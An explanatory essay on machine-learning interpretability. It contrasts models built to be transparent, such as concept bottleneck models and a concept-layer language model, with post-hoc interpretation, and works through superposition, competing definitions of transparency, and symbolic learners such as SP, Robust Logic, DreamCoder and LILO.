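# Transparent by construction or interpreted afterwards: can a model's concepts be read off directly?

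## What does it mean to read a concept off a model?

Interpretability is the study of what a machine learning model has learned and why it gives the answers it gives. Designers can build a model so that the parts producing the output already carry labels a person can read, such as a rule in English or a score marked "red wing". This approach is called transparency by construction. They can also train an ordinary neural network without such labels and then look for parts that make sense to a person, which is called post-hoc interpretability. Researchers who use either approach talk about finding "concepts" inside a model, but they don't always mean the same thing.

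### Two bird classifiers

Take a program that looks at a photograph and gives the species of the bird in it. Suppose it knows only three species and works in two stages. One stage turns the pixels into a short list of numbers, the middle layer. The other turns that list into a score for each species. (All the values for this example are invented.)

In the named version, the middle layer has two numbers and each has a name. For one photograph an inspector sees "red wing: 0.9" and "hooked beak: 0.1", on a scale from 0 for absent to 1 for present. The rest is multiplication and addition, so the inspector can follow it by hand:

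| Species | Formula for the score | Score | Probability | Score with "red wing" at 0 | Probability with "red wing" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 4 × red wing − 2 × hooked beak | 3.4 | 96% | −0.2 | 9% |
| Red-tailed hawk | 5 × hooked beak − red wing | −0.4 | 2% | 0.5 | 18% |
| American crow | 2 − 3 × red wing − hooked beak | −0.8 | 1% | 1.9 | 73% |

The score is a logit, the number each possible output gets before it becomes a probability. The program converts logits to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The last two columns show an intervention, in which somebody sets a unit to a chosen value and observes the output. With "red wing" set to zero, the classifier switches to crow, a sensible guess for a black bird with no red on it, though the bird in the photograph still has its red wing. Koh,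 Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built a full-size classifier along these lines in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, and they stress that their interventions change the model's value for a concept, not the concept in reality.

In the unnamed version, the middle layer holds six numbers. For the same photograph, the inspector sees 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, 2.44, −0.58 and 0.90, followed by the same answer, blackbird at 96%. The inspector can still intervene, and setting the fourth number to zero lowers the blackbird's probability to, say, 40%. This shows that the number matters, but not what it represents. It could be red feathers, the reeds that blackbirds perch on, or some mixture that isn't named in any field guide.

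Each of these numbers is the value of a unit, meaning any internal part of a model that takes a value during computation. Here the units are neurons, while in other systems they are rules or symbols. The full list of values for one photograph is the model's representation of that photograph. A concept is an idea that a person recognises, like *red wing*, which birdwatchers had long before any network was trained on it. A name is the word or description that somebody attaches to a unit for human readers. The arithmetic in the table doesn't use the names, so swapping the two names would leave every output unchanged.

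Training ties the word to the unit. A network starts with more or less arbitrary weights (the multipliers in the table), and an algorithm adjusts them step by step to reduce the training loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. In the unnamed version, the loss counts only mistakes about the species, so the six middle numbers take whatever values help identify it. In the named version, the loss also grows when the "red wing" unit differs from the label that human annotators supplied. Koh and colleagues trained on 11,788 photographs covering 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) gives "has_wing_color_red" as an example of an attribute name.

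A network can lower its loss without looking at the part of the bird that a concept names. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, describe how a "curved beak" score could follow cues to the species elsewhere in the picture. If someone then looks at the beak and corrects the score, the rest of the network uses the corrected number as evidence about the species.

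### More concepts than neurons

We can sometimes tell what an unnamed number represents by seeing which photographs raise it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in an image network that respond cleanly to curves. They find such neurons rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting concepts share neurons.

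Suppose a layer of the bird classifier has two neurons but must represent three concepts. It can represent each concept as a pattern across both neurons: (1, 0) for red wing, (−0.5, 0.87) for hooked beak, and (−0.5, −0.87) for webbed feet. Plotted on a graph, these patterns are three arrows 120 degrees apart. A later layer computes how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's value by the corresponding number in that concept's pattern and adding the results.

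A photograph with only a red wing sets the neurons to (1, 0). The reading for red wing is 1, and the other two readings are −0.5. Networks commonly include a step that turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves only red wing. With a red wing and a hooked beak together, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and both concepts read about 0.5, which is weaker than it should be but still the right pair. If all three concepts appear at once, their patterns add to (0, 0) and every reading is zero, so the scheme works well only when concepts rarely appear together. An inspector who watches only the first neuron sees it go up for red wings and down for hooked beaks and webbed feet, and will struggle to name what it represents.

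Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to do this by themselves when trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions. When the features were present nearly all the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition as a chain of inequalities, in which the number of features active at any one moment is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of features.

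*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several concepts don't prove it, because they can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple one. If two neurons represent two concepts with the patterns (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), each neuron responds to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to these mixed responses in a trained network.

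A concept may be represented by a pattern across many neurons, which an inspector has to find before naming it. Sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to find such patterns, are one popular tool.

### When the name arrives

The two bird classifiers differ in when, if ever, a person names a unit, and this difference also works fairly well for grouping other systems.

In the named version, people list the concepts before training, and the loss pushes the model's units to match them. An inspector can read the trained units straight away, though a unit may respond to something other than the concept it is named after. The model also has units only for concepts that someone thought to list.

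With post-hoc methods, the name comes after training. An inspector might collect the hundred photographs that drive the fourth number highest, notice red wings in most of them, write "red wing" beside it, and then set the number to zero to see whether the model stops identifying blackbirds. The name is a hypothesis about a unit that already exists. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two directions of work. In reverse engineering, researchers start from a component and try to work out what it does, while in concept-based interpretability they start from a concept and look for a component that matches it. They may choose the word for that concept before they search, but the word played no part in shaping the network.

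Some methods name concepts after one model is trained but before another is. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) takes units that a sparse autoencoder found in an existing image network, names them, and trains a small new classifier on top of them. In one test, the classifier had to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds using five units per class. The researchers used the units' names to sort them by hand into bird and non-bird concepts, then removed one group or the other to see the effect.

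Most units in most networks never get a name, usually because nobody has looked for one, though there may also be no suitable name. Barez and colleagues use "concept" broadly, for any distinct, reusable piece of information, including pieces with no natural human description. Elhage and colleagues similarly suggest that if AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relied on some chemical structure new to science, people might not understand it at first. A name may become possible later, as in an example Sharkey and colleagues cite of a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) through a Fourier transform, a way of rewriting numbers as waves. Researchers worked out what the network was doing only in retrospect, and could then name a unit that previously had no name.

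None of this depends on whether the units are discrete. A discrete unit is either on or off, whereas a graded one can take values in between. Named units can be graded even though words feel discrete, as the "red wing" score of 0.9 shows. A real example comes from MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that ran on hand-written rules and attached a certainty factor between −1 and 1 to every fact. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* lists a few facts of the kind a typical consultation produces. Two of them, in terms any doctor can read, identify the same bacterium as *Pseudomonas* with certainty 0.8 and as *E. coli* with certainty 0.15.

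*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) covers the reverse case, in which the units are discrete but have no names. It modifies trained language models so that selected parts inside each layer express their output as a sum of a few entries, or codes, from a fixed list. Each code is either in use or not. It starts as an index number, and people guess its meaning later from examples. If a code comes on around "candle", "matches" and "lighters", it may have to do with fire, and the next step is to switch it on and see whether the model starts writing about fire. Discrete codes make the guessing easier, because with ordinary neurons, faint activations may always carry something important that nobody noticed.

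### From expert systems to trained networks

Early expert programs were normally built from readable units. MYCIN grew to about 500 rules, one of which concludes that an organism is probably *Bacteroides*, with certainty 0.6, if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. A doctor could type WHY to see which rule had prompted a question, or HOW to see where a fact came from. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, observe that if the rules are informative enough, explaining a decision can simply mean printing them. But *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* objects that such rules often compress a deeper model of disease, which is needed to justify them. Cyc was an attempt to build the same kind of system for common sense. Lenat (1995), who led the project, described an expert system covering all everyday objects and actions, with assertions such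 as that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, report that the project had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years, and that its staff had written tens of millions of assertions by hand. Cyc could print a full trace of its reasoning for any argument. Its general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team turned it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners, which could often produce a hundred-step argument in seconds. Lenat and Marcus hoped to pair Cyc with language models. Liu's obituary for the project, *Cyc*, puts its cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

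Koh and colleagues recall that models that used named concepts to recognise faces and animals existed by 2009, and that networks trained directly from pixels to answers soon beat them on accuracy. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for a while, readability by design was mostly a property of simple models such as linear regression. A network whose concepts can't be read is tolerable if it only sorts bird photographs, because anybody with a field guide can check the answers.

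Not understanding how a network works is a more serious problem when it writes software or gives medical advice. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed, and rightly so, to learn that developers don't understand how their own systems work. Developers lack this understanding because networks are trained to reduce a loss. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process, while the network learns the capabilities. Barez and colleagues call the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Behavioural tests close only part of this gap, because they can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one.

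## What should count as transparency?

Amodei's worry that developers don't understand their own systems leaves open what it would take to understand one. Researchers mean several things by "transparent", and a model can be transparent in one sense and opaque in the others. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that the word can describe an AI system or the position of the person who wants to know something about it. In the second sense, one program could be transparent to the engineer who wrote it and opaque to the patient whose scan it classifies. Philosophers who define the term tend to ask what an expert with full access could find out, rather than what the patient could.

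### Following the whole and reading the parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) complained that many researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three things they could mean. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns what people can prove about training. They can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they can't prove this for modern deep networks.

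The second stage of the named bird classifier is both simulatable and decomposable, while the first stage, which works on pixels, is neither.

Even when an input has a plain meaning, its weight can mislead a reader who doesn't know what other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more often, a model with no input for frailty may link vaccination to higher risk.

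A large decision tree can be hard to understand as a whole even when each part is easy to understand. Suppose a hospital decides whom to admit with a flowchart of 10,000 nodes. About half are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the rest are final answers. Any nurse can read any node. If the tree is balanced, each patient passes through 12 or 13 questions, so a nurse can check one decision in a couple of minutes.

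A person could read all 10,000 nodes in about 28 hours, at ten seconds each, but understanding the tree is harder. To find out whether two patients who differ only in age could ever get different answers, the reader has to compare routes through the tree. The 5,000 answers make about 12.5 million pairs, which would take about four years of nonstop work at ten seconds a pair. A computer could do this search quickly, so the readable nodes are still useful to someone who can't hold the whole tree in mind.

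Lipton concludes that simulatability might need two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the length of a single calculation. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton's wording leaves it unclear whether being able to trace one route through the model is enough. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to judging a model by a single route. The only route anyone can trace might be the one that immediately prints an error message, and few people would call that program transparent. Requiring a person to trace every route doesn't work either, because there are endlessly many possible inputs. Creel argues that the person needs to know how the parts work together.

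Creel makes a similar point against the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Checking a long program this way could take longer than a human lifetime. Even after examining every step, the checker might still not know how the steps combine to produce the result.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

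Creel divides the knowledge an expert might want into three kinds. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. An expert can have any of these without the others.

Creel's examples come from science. Climate modellers patch their programs with kludges, fixes that work but have no basis in theory, and these can leave even experts unsure which algorithm the whole program follows. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute. When they computed it with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors their field hadn't known about. On a balloon-borne telescope, cosmic rays can flip stored bits and corrupt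 the data, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

An expert who has all of a neural network's weights can in principle trace every neuron's response to a picture. Creel points out that the expert may still not know why the network classified the picture correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. The expert knows the algorithm that trained the network but not the one the network learned, so the network lacks functional transparency.

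Creel and Lipton disagree about whether explanations produced after training count as transparency. LIME, a popular tool for producing them, fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. It might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the factors that led a medical program to diagnose flu. Lipton puts post-hoc explanation in a separate category. Creel counts LIME's list as a partial form of functional transparency, but grants that the original program never builds such a list and that the list is not much use for finding faults in how the program works. The list could still expose a strange correlation, such as toe injuries that raise the predicted chance of short sight.

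Another of Creel's cases makes the broader usage look reasonable. Google researchers produced images that their network classified strongly as dumbbells, and many of the dumbbells had arms attached. The researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without somebody holding it. They learned something true about the network and its training data, although nobody had designed any part of the network to be readable.

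### Which properties make a network opaque?

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) asks where the opacity comes from and first distinguishes two kinds. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters resulted from its training data. Both are kinds of functional opacity in Creel's scheme.

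Writers have blamed five properties of neural networks for making them opaque. Networks are big, use continuous numbers, are nonlinear, have hidden units with no defined meaning, and learn from small batches of data in a particular order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a small model that everybody accepts as transparent, such as a short decision tree, and asking whether the model becomes opaque.

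Neither continuous numbers nor nonlinearity makes a model opaque. A rule about people who are over a certain height and older than 15 uses continuous numbers and is easy to follow. Søgaard gives an example of a nonlinear function with two steps. If x is over 30, the first step returns 3x + 4, and otherwise it returns x. If that result is over 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3, and otherwise it leaves it unchanged. An input of 10 stays 10, an input of 20 becomes 83, and an input of 40 becomes 124 and then 499. A patient reader can work out what the function does for any x.

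Søgaard argues that most of us could not understand a decision tree with thousands or millions of nested conditions, or a naive Bayes classifier (which treats each word of a text as separate evidence) with a million parameters. Yet both can be transparent in their training despite their size. Each parameter of the classifier is a simple frequency, such as how often "good" appears in positive reviews, and anybody can check it by counting.

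Conversely, people can easily follow the predictions of a network with only two parameters, but their final values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, and developers don't usually record that order. ID5R also learns step by step but avoids this problem, because it produces the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

The most debatable part of the argument concerns hidden units without names. Søgaard compares them to mass, which we can compute as density times volume and then use as a single quantity. Combining inputs this way doesn't confuse anyone until the combinations get large, so the problem is again one of size. But mass already has a name and a place in physics. A rule might reject a loan whenever feature 3 is above 0.5, even though nobody knows what feature 3 measures. Søgaard's definition seems to make this rule transparent, because an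 expert can say exactly why any application failed. Lipton's decomposability, which a rejected applicant would probably prefer, excludes the rule because it requires the inputs themselves to be interpretable.

Søgaard also compares networks with human decision-makers. In one example, a doctor's sleep apnoea patients have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. When the next patient with bushy eyebrows gets the same diagnosis, neither the patient nor the doctor can be sure that the eyebrows played no part. Investigators can at least inspect every calculation in a network, however many there are. Lipton likewise notes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

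### Readable parts on the path to the output

In their survey, Gao and colleagues propose a rule, called causal necessity, for sorting modern language models into those built to be readable and those that people interpret afterwards. Under this rule, a design is intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Neither Lipton nor Creel gives a rule for sorting these models.

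A common counterexample is a probe, a small separate classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's internal values. The probe may detect "sports" with high accuracy, but the model might not use that information, and deleting the probe doesn't change the model's output. In the named bird classifier, by contrast, setting "red wing" to zero changed the prediction from blackbird to crow.

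The test excludes probes well but is otherwise permissive. The six unnamed numbers in the other bird classifier also lie on the path, so someone must judge separately whether a component is readable. The test also sets no minimum for how much the readable components must contribute to the output. Gao and colleagues accept designs with a side channel, a second route that carries information past the named concepts, and describe them as trading some fidelity for capability. If the side channel accounted for 99% of the output, changing the named concepts would still change the output a little, and the design would pass. The survey says that the field has no rigorous, widely accepted definition of intrinsic interpretability.

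Guide Labs developed Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of concepts just before its output. The company's paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives a stricter definition by setting five conditions for calling such a model inherently interpretable.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The units in the explanation take part in computing the output | A probe detects "sports", but the model doesn't use the probe |
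| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance | The predicted drop is 4 and the observed drop is 1 |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the kind of intervention used | A tester sets a unit to 50 when it has never gone above 1 |
| Interpretation | The description of each unit is accurate | A unit described as "sports" also responds to gender |
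| Coverage | The units account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developers report the rest | The units account for 5% and nobody mentions the other 95% |

Guide Labs groups nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. The definition always applies to particular kinds of explanation and intervention. Guide Labs says that a model can satisfy it without being understandable as a whole.

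Validity is the least obvious of the five, and Guide Labs had trouble with it. When the team tried to steer an early version of Steerling-8B by adding a concept's pattern to the model's internal values, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the team added the pattern. The team attributed this to training, which had not included such interventions, and later added them.

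### Splitting a logit

For a model of this kind, the logit of a possible next word y is a sum:

logit(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Each φ is one concept's contribution, which equals the value of the concept's unit times a fixed weight that links the concept to the word. The last term, ρ, is the residual, the part of the logit that no concept accounts for.

Suppose a model has read "The crowd cheered the late" and is about to choose between "goal" and "train". With invented numbers, the logit for "goal" might split like this:

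| Part | Value | Weight for "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Excitement | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Formal tone | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Unit 17 (no name) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| Logit | | | 6.0 |

The example includes unit 17 because Steerling-8B has both concepts that Guide Labs named before training and concepts that the model formed by itself. To measure coverage, Guide Labs totals the contributions of each kind, adds the absolute values of the two totals, and divides that sum by itself plus the size of the residual. In the example, the named concepts total 4, the unnamed one contributes 1, and the residual has size 1, so coverage is (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. Counting only the named concepts as covered lowers the share to 4/6, or 0.67.

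Steerling-8B's published coverage, averaged over many predictions, is 0.876. That figure includes 101,196 unnamed concepts as well as 33,732 named ones, so the share a person can read from the names is lower.

Next, an inspector wants to know what would happen without "sports". According to the table, the logit should drop by 4.0. The inspector sets the unit to zero, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates the logit as 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0. This is 4.0 below the original 6.0, as predicted. If "train" has a logit of 3 and "sports" contributes nothing to it, the probability of "goal" falls from 95% to 27%.

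This exact match depends on where the inspector intervenes. Suppose the inspector removes "sports" at an earlier layer and lets the model recalculate everything that follows. Excitement might then fall from 0.5 to 0.1, because the excitement was about sports, and the residual might shrink to 0.8. The new logit is 0 + 0.1 − 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the observed drop is 4.6 against a prediction of 4.0. The explanation passes with a tolerance of 1 but fails with a tolerance of 0.5. Guide Labs steers Steerling-8B partly through its earlier layers, so the split at the final step doesn't by itself predict how the text will change.

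The residual is whatever remains of the model's internal values after subtracting the concepts, so adding it back gives the right total however good or bad the concepts are. The total would be right even if the "sports" unit held random numbers. The inspector also has to hold the residual fixed when removing "sports". If the program recalculated it, the residual would grow by 4.0 and the logit would stay at 6.0, so the test would not show whether the logit depended on "sports".

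Guide Labs recognises that a split can be exact and still explain almost nothing if the residual accounts for most of the prediction, so the definition includes coverage. Removing the residual automatically raises coverage to 1.0, but it made predictions clearly worse when the team tried it on a smaller model, so they kept the residual.

### A wrong name on a working unit

Guide Labs also gives an example of leakage, in which a unit called "sports" carries hidden information about gender. Suppose the unit takes the value 0.6 for any text about a match, plus 0.2 if the people in the text are men. The crowd in the example is watching a men's match, so the unit's value is 0.8. It contributes 4.0 to "goal", of which 3.0 comes from sport and 1.0 from gender.

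All three causal conditions still hold. The unit helps compute the output, removing it lowers the logit by 4.0 as the explanation predicts, and the intervention is valid because zero is an ordinary value for the unit. But the unit's name is wrong, or at least incomplete. An auditor who wanted to know whether gender affects the prediction might look for a unit called "gender", find none, and report that gender has no effect.

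Setting the unit to zero can't reveal the problem, because that removes sport and gender together. The auditor has to change the input instead, for example by rewriting the text so that women play the same match. The unit's value then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although the amount of sport in the text hasn't changed.

Leakage can improve the coverage score. If the unit responded to sport alone and the 1.0 that comes from gender moved to the residual, the residual would double to 2.0 and coverage would fall from 0.83 to (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. A developer who cared only about coverage would have a reason to prefer the leaky unit. Guide Labs' definition sets a numerical tolerance for agreement and a threshold for coverage, but no numerical limit on how incomplete a name may be, so checking names takes separate experiments.

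### Four properties that can come apart

Most of these disagreements concern four properties. A model has readable parts if a person can understand each unit and how it affects the output. It has a readable whole if a person can also work out how the units behave together, across all the inputs the model might get. The names given to its units are true if they describe what the units respond to and leave out nothing important. The model has a readable learning process if a person can explain how the training data led to the finished model.

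| System | Readable parts | Readable whole | True names | Readable learning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree with 10,000 nodes | Yes | No | Yes, if the inputs are what their labels say | Yes, if the order of the data doesn't matter |
| Language model with the leaky "sports" unit | Only in the concept layer | No | No | No |
| Network with two parameters | Yes | Yes | Only if its inputs have accurate labels | No |

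Which kind of transparency matters depends on who is asking. A patient who wants to contest one decision by the hospital's tree needs one readable, accurately labelled route through it and can ignore the other 5,000 or so. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever treats men and women differently needs the whole tree, or a program that can search it. An engineer who suspects that bad records caused the mistake needs to know how the data produced the tree.

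## How does a system learn when its units are strings, rules, programs or sentences?

The "red wing" unit in the bird classifier is a number that somebody labelled, and the label can be wrong. Some systems instead store items that people can already read, such as strings of letters, logical rules, computer programs or English sentences. These systems learn by adding, merging and rewriting the items. An engineer might hope to follow this learning one change at a time, but of the four designs below, only the one that works on strings doesn't use a neural network.

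### Strings: store a repeated chunk once

Gerard Wolff's SP system stores patterns, which are rows of symbols such as letters. The program can do nothing with symbols except check whether two of them match. Symbols have no built-in meaning, unlike the plus sign in arithmetic. *Transparency and granularity in the SP Theory of Intelligence* (Wolff, 2021) describes learning as compression, in which the program turns a large set of incoming patterns into a smaller stored set by merging whatever repeats.

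Suppose the program receives these 35 letters, with no spaces:

redwingsingsredwingfliesredwingeats

The chunk "redwing" occurs three times. The program can store its seven letters once, put a code such as % in front of them, and write the code wherever the chunk used to be. The text shrinks to %sings%flies%eats, which is 17 symbols, and the stored entry takes another 8. The total is 25, so the code has saved 10 symbols. For a chunk of length L that occurs n times, with a code of length c, the rule is:

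saving = (n − 1) × L − (n + 1) × c

The chunk "ing" occurs four times but saves only 4 symbols, and "in" saves 1, so "redwing" is the best choice. Once "redwing" is stored, "ing" remains in only two places, the stored entry and "sings", so giving it a code would save nothing. Real SP patterns have codes at both ends, which makes the savings a little smaller. Wolff's example of a chunk worth storing after only two appearances is the 45-letter name of a lung disease, while a short chunk like "si" has to appear more often.

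The program found the word "redwing" in the example without being told what a word is. Wolff reports that the SP program has also recovered words and grammatical rules from samples of an artificial, English-like language without spaces or punctuation. In an earlier paper, *The SP Theory of Intelligence* (2015), Wolff expects that the structures it learns will normally be ones that people find natural. Compression alone doesn't guarantee this. If every "redwing" in the example had come after a word ending in s, then "sredwing" would have saved 12 symbols, and the program would have stored a chunk that isn't a word.

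To analyse a new sentence, the program looks for stored patterns that match parts of it and lines them up underneath, a method Wolff adapted from the way biologists compare DNA sequences. It keeps the combinations that compress the sentence best and extends them until it finds no more good matches. For the sentence "fortune favours the brave", the result has nine stored patterns below the sentence, one per row. One is "N 4 f o r t u n e #N". The N and #N mark the ends of a noun, and the 4 distinguishes this noun from others. A reader can see that the program treated "fortune" as a noun and which pattern made it do so.

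Wolff says the program gives a very full audit trail of its recognition, reasoning, language analysis and learning. In Creel's terms this is run transparency, a record of what happened on one occasion, and it seems a fair description of the nine rows. An audit trail for a four-word sentence is easy to read partly because the sentence is so short. A user also had to supply the patterns in the nine rows, including the label N, because the program still has unsolved problems with learning. It can't yet handle two-dimensional patterns either, so it couldn't classify a photograph of a bird. In 2015 Wolff acknowledged that the SP system had won no competitions and that no company had put it in a product.

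### Rules: label who did what to whom

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants language models to learn rules about relationships that a text describes. Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, represents a passage as a scene, which is a list of the things it mentions and the relations between them. If Bob insulted Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue took revenge on Bob, the scene is:

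x = Bob, y = Joe, z = Sue; Insulted(x, y), Likes(z, y), Revenges(z, x)

A learner might infer from many scenes that if x insulted somebody whom z likes, then z takes revenge on x. In Valiant's framework, Robust Logic, a rule must instead list several possible grounds for revenge, joined by "or", and the whole list must be true in roughly the cases where revenge happens and false in the others. A rule that misses most cases of revenge therefore counts as inaccurate, even if revenge happens whenever the rule predicts it.

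An earlier version of Robust Logic needed a yes-or-no variable for every pair of positions in the text that a relation might connect. In a 1,000-word passage, the relation "likes" alone would need about a million variables. Valiant's 2026 proposal splits each relation into two tags, one for the doer and one for the recipient, and attaches them to individual words.

| Word | Tags taken from the text | Tags to predict |
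|---|---|---|
| Bob | Insulted-1 | Revenges-2 |
| Joe | Insulted-2, Likes-2 | |
| Sue | Likes-1 | Revenges-1 |

The condition for revenge is now a test on four tags. One word must have Insulted-1, another must have both Insulted-2 and Likes-2, and a third must have Likes-1. Because the three words could be anywhere in the passage, the full formula repeats this test for every combination of positions and joins the results with "or". This is a k-DNF formula, where k is the number of items in each test, here 4. Valiant showed in 1984 that a computer can learn k-DNF formulas efficiently from examples if k is fixed.

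The new paper proves that each rule of a certain basic form has a matching k-DNF, and that the formula predicts the right tags in any scene where no relation occurs twice. The condition matters because the tags don't record who is paired with whom. Adding "Joan likes Bill" to the story gives Joan the tag Likes-1. Joe still has Likes-2, so the formula wrongly predicts that Joan will take revenge on Bob for insulting Joe, whom Joan may never have met.

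Valiant isn't very worried about this, because the system wouldn't actually use the formula. It would train an ordinary network, such as a transformer (the design behind current language models), on the tagged text, and tests would show whether the network made mistakes like the one about Joan. The formula is meant to show that a suitable rule exists and that a computer can learn it. Valiant says we can't assume the network learns exactly that rule.

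An inspector can therefore read only the tags that go into the network and those that come out, for example to check whether the program has tagged Sue or Joan as the avenger. The rule that produced the tag is in the network's weights, which are unreadable. A separate language-analysis program adds the input tags and must also work out whether "he" in the third sentence means Joe or Bob. If it gets this wrong, the rules start from false information, but the inspector can still see the false tag.

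Readable tags also help when a conclusion takes several steps. Valiant's example is whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine. Few people have read the answer anywhere, but most can work it out by combining separate things they know. Suppose a system does this with two learned rules, each right in at least 90% of cases. At worst their mistakes never overlap, so both rules are right at least 80% of the time. This guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the training scenes and the system actually applies the two rules whose accuracy was measured. Valiant proposes that the network output its tags after each step so that the next step can use them. A standard language model, by contrast, passes on only the words it has written and loses any relational information it worked out internally.

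It isn't clear how hard the learning would be on real text. In the worst case, the number of tests in a formula grows as the passage length to the power k, which for 1,000 words and k = 4 is a trillion. If the related words are always within 20 words of each other, the number is closer to 160,000. Valiant says the proposal needs experiments but reports none with the new tags. In an earlier, laptop-scale study, Robust Logic with a different encoding improved guesses of missing words.

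### Programs: build a library of functions

The SP system can only merge chunks that are exactly the same, or nearly so. Programs allow a more flexible kind of merging. Take three short drawing programs:

- Repeat 3 times: draw a side, turn 1/3 of a circle.
- Repeat 4 times: draw a side, turn 1/4 of a circle.
- Repeat 6 times: draw a side, turn 1/6 of a circle.

One function can draw a triangle, a square or a hexagon, whereas no single string covers all three. The function draws a side, turns 1/n of a circle, and repeats these two steps until it has done them n times. A system with this function in its library can draw any of the three shapes with one call and one number, n. It can also draw a pentagon, which wasn't among the examples.

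Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) built *DreamCoder*, a system that finds such functions. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, each given as examples of what the program should produce. It first searches for programs that solve the tasks. It then rewrites the solutions to expose shared parts, and adds a part to the library if doing so reduces the total length of the library and the solutions. Finally, it trains a neural network on solved tasks and randomly generated programs to predict which functions a task is likely to need. The cycle then repeats with a larger library and a better-trained network to guide the search.

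Learned functions can build on each other. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. Sorting a list was then easy, because the program only had to collect the nth largest number for each n. The researchers estimated that a blind search for the same program, starting from the basic operations, would take more than 10⁷² years.

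An inspector can read every line of the sorting program, but the function that finds the nth largest number is named only "concept_15". To find out what it does, the inspector has to read its definition, then the definitions of the other numbered functions it uses, and so on down to the basic operations. The definition is complete and exact, unlike any description available for an unnamed neuron, but a library with hundreds of such functions would take a long time to read.

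*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having a language model name the functions LILO learns. It finds programs using a language model and a conventional search, and a separate algorithm turns the parts that the programs share into functions. LILO then gives the language model each new function with examples of its use, and the model writes a name and a short description. In text-editing tasks, for example, LILO turned a list of alternatives (a or e or i and so on) into a function for "vowel".

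LILO's language model also uses the library to write new programs, and it did this better when the functions had descriptive names. As in the bird classifier, swapping two names wouldn't change what a finished program does, but it could lead the language model to pick the wrong function when writing the next program. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the names accurate even if no one inspects the library.

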